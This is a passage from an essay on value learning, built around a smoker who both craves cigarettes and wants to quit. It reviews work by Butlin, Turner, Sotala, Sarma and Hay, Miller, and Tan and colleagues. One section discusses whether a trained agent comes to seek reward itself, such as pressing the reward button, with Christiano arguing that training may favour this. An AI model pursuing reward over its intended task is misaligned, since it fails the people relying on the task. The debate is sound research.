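| Attitudes such as desires and beliefs about what is good | Craving a cigarette; believing that he should stop |
| Values that the brain computes outside awareness | A cached value for lighting up |
| Dispositions to take pleasure in things or treat them as rewards | Little enjoyment; perhaps a strong response to nicotine |

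Butlin tests a target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person. He applies this test to the reward function, which he takes to be an innate disposition to treat some things as rewards in learning. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact are probably rewarding from the start, while injury and illness are punishing. People have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends.

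This makes the reward function look fundamental, because a person's other values depend on it and on what he happens to have encountered. A life rich in reward would plausibly include good food, company and little pain. If some researchers are right that making progress in learning is itself rewarding, it would also include some knowledge and achievement.

Butlin also gives reasons for pessimism. Because an animal's brain has to produce its own reward signal, one could argue that the part of the brain that learns is the true agent and the rest of the body is part of its environment. Direct brain stimulation could then provide a high-reward life. If pleasure and reward are the same thing, the experience machine would also provide one. Nicotine presents a milder version of the problem, since a system that maximised a smoker's reward might keep him supplied with cigarettes.

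People may not have a single reward function. Butlin points out that if their several learning systems use different ones, there is no unique function to learn, and if reinforcement learning is a poor model of people, there may be none at all. Several systems could still pursue the same rewards, as planning and habit do in the theory by Daw and colleagues. Evidence that mice have a separate dopamine signal for threats is more of a problem for a single function. Haas (2023) assumes in *The Evaluative Mind* that people's minds assign rewards to what they sense, but leaves open how. Until someone can explain that, an AI system would have trouble identifying even one human reward function.

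### What reward does to an agent

Even a unique reward function might not describe what a person values. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it, without making the agent want reward. In one of his examples, rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later discovers the button that delivers the reward, it has no particular reason to press it, because its training has not strengthened any thoughts about the button.

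Some proofs guarantee that a learner will end up with the most rewarding behaviour, but only if it explores very thoroughly. Turner notes that a person who learned this way would be bound to travel across the world for cocaine if it was rewarding enough, whereas real people can avoid ever trying it. The smoker did try cigarettes, and their reward strengthened his habit, but he does not now value whatever nicotine does to his brain. On Turner's account, giving him more reward would change him without necessarily giving him anything he wants.

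In reply to the essay, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that once a system understands its world well, choosing actions because they lead to reward will usually get more reward than trying to complete the task, so training will tend to favour choosing actions that way. He also thought that people were weak evidence for Turner's view because their brains do much more than search for reward. Another researcher, Steve Byrnes, replied that he preferred the more modest claim that an agent will not *necessarily* try to maximise reward. If completing the task and getting the reward coincide early on, an agent might come to want either one, or both.

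Turner thinks that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This suggests that people care about something close to reward, at least weakly. In 2023 he added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust how likely an agent is to take each action. People also plan, so his conclusion may not apply to them. The modest version of his claim, that knowing what trained someone does not establish what they now want, is well supported. The reward function would still matter, because it influences which values an agent acquires. *Reward Function Design*, for instance, takes human social instincts as evidence that some reward functions can produce agents that are not ruthless.

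### Feelings and inherited emotions

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, suggests that people acquire values by forming concepts of situations in which they have received rewards and coming to value those situations for their own sake. The good or bad feeling attached to each concept would represent at least part of the brain's estimate of its value. This could explain how feelings spread from one situation to others that might lead to it. Someone who is afraid of snakes may start to avoid the zoo, and later any conversation in which a friend might suggest going there, much as value spreads backwards in a learning model.

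Sotala's preliminary conjecture is that liking should take priority over wanting, because wanting without liking seems to him closer to a compulsion than to a value. This gives a sensible result for the smoker, whose bad feeling about being a smoker would count but whose craving would not. But the bad feeling might come from other people's disapproval. Huckleberry Finn felt both guilt about helping Jim and affection for him, so a map of his feelings would contain both sides of the conflict. Sotala suggests that a system could predict how a person's reasoning would resolve such conflicts, but admits that his framework doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires.

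As a safeguard, he also proposes judging the system's own actions by the person's values. A system could not rewrite someone's mind to make him easier to please unless this accorded with his present values. The smoker might well approve of a treatment that removed his craving but reject one that removed his wish to stop.

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divide human values into what people share with other mammals, what human intelligence adds, and what thousands of years of culture have produced. For the mammalian part, they use seven emotional systems described by Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. An AI system would begin with these as a rough guess about what people value and refine it by observing them. With this starting point, it should need fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

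This approach may reveal that a conflict is shallower than it looks. In Sarma and Hay's example, one friend wants Indian food and another wants Italian, but the first really wants spice and the second wants noodles, so Thai food suits both. The smoker might likewise discover that he mainly misses the company of the people he smokes with. But a list of inherited emotions doesn't rank them. Sarma and Hay link the seeking system to dopamine, which is also central to craving, so the smoker's craving could count as expressing one of his basic values. They present the list only as a starting point, and favoring his resolution would still require some other basis.

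### Whether the type of value matters

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that AI researchers should distinguish between types of value, including reflexes, emotions and conscious preferences. The types differ in how readily people trade them off. Most people will give up their choice of film for a small benefit, but many would not break a religious commandment whatever they were offered. They also support different predictions. A smoker's habit of lighting up after dinner suggests that he will smoke after dinner tomorrow, but very little else. If he has resolved to quit for his health, he may also want to exercise more. If he has promised his daughter that he will quit, he may refuse even one cigarette.

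Miller also raises an objection to his own view. A sufficiently powerful program, trained on vast records of what people write, buy, watch and do, might discover all these types unaided, just as AlphaGo learned from records of human games and then beat the best Go players. He answers that people would still need to check the program's conclusions, which would be hard if its categories made no sense to them. It would also be easy to overlook a type of value that nobody had thought to test. The rules of Go also determine who has won, but a program that described the smoker's habit, craving and resolution perfectly would still have no comparable rule for deciding which should guide his assistant.

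### The duties of a good assistant

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. People construct their preferences from their values and circumstances, and these preferences change. If the smoker's preferences have adapted to an addictive environment, his current preferences may be no better informed than his earlier ones. They propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the role should have a say in those norms. They point out that current training already works somewhat like this, since people who rate a chatbot's answers mostly judge whether the answers are helpful, truthful or harmless, not what would be best for themselves.

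For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, which does not assume that it knows what someone wants or pretend that one option is better when a choice is truly hard. It understands that a person's values can take priority over his immediate requests, but it lets those values change and does not manipulate him.

Suppose the smoker asks for cigarettes at ten at night. A shop's ordering system might sell them to him, while a quit-smoking programme he had joined might refuse. A general assistant could mention his resolution and ask if he had changed his mind. This is an advantage over the other proposals, because the assistant can respond reasonably before anyone has settled which evaluation is authoritative.

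If he says that he has changed his mind, however, the assistant has to decide whether to believe him. It can't respect his values without some view about which of his evaluations count as his values. He could help by telling the assistant in the morning how to treat requests he makes at night, and perhaps by requiring a day's delay before he can cancel that instruction. This would give his morning judgement more authority than his evening one, but someone would still have to decide whether his morning judgement deserved that authority.
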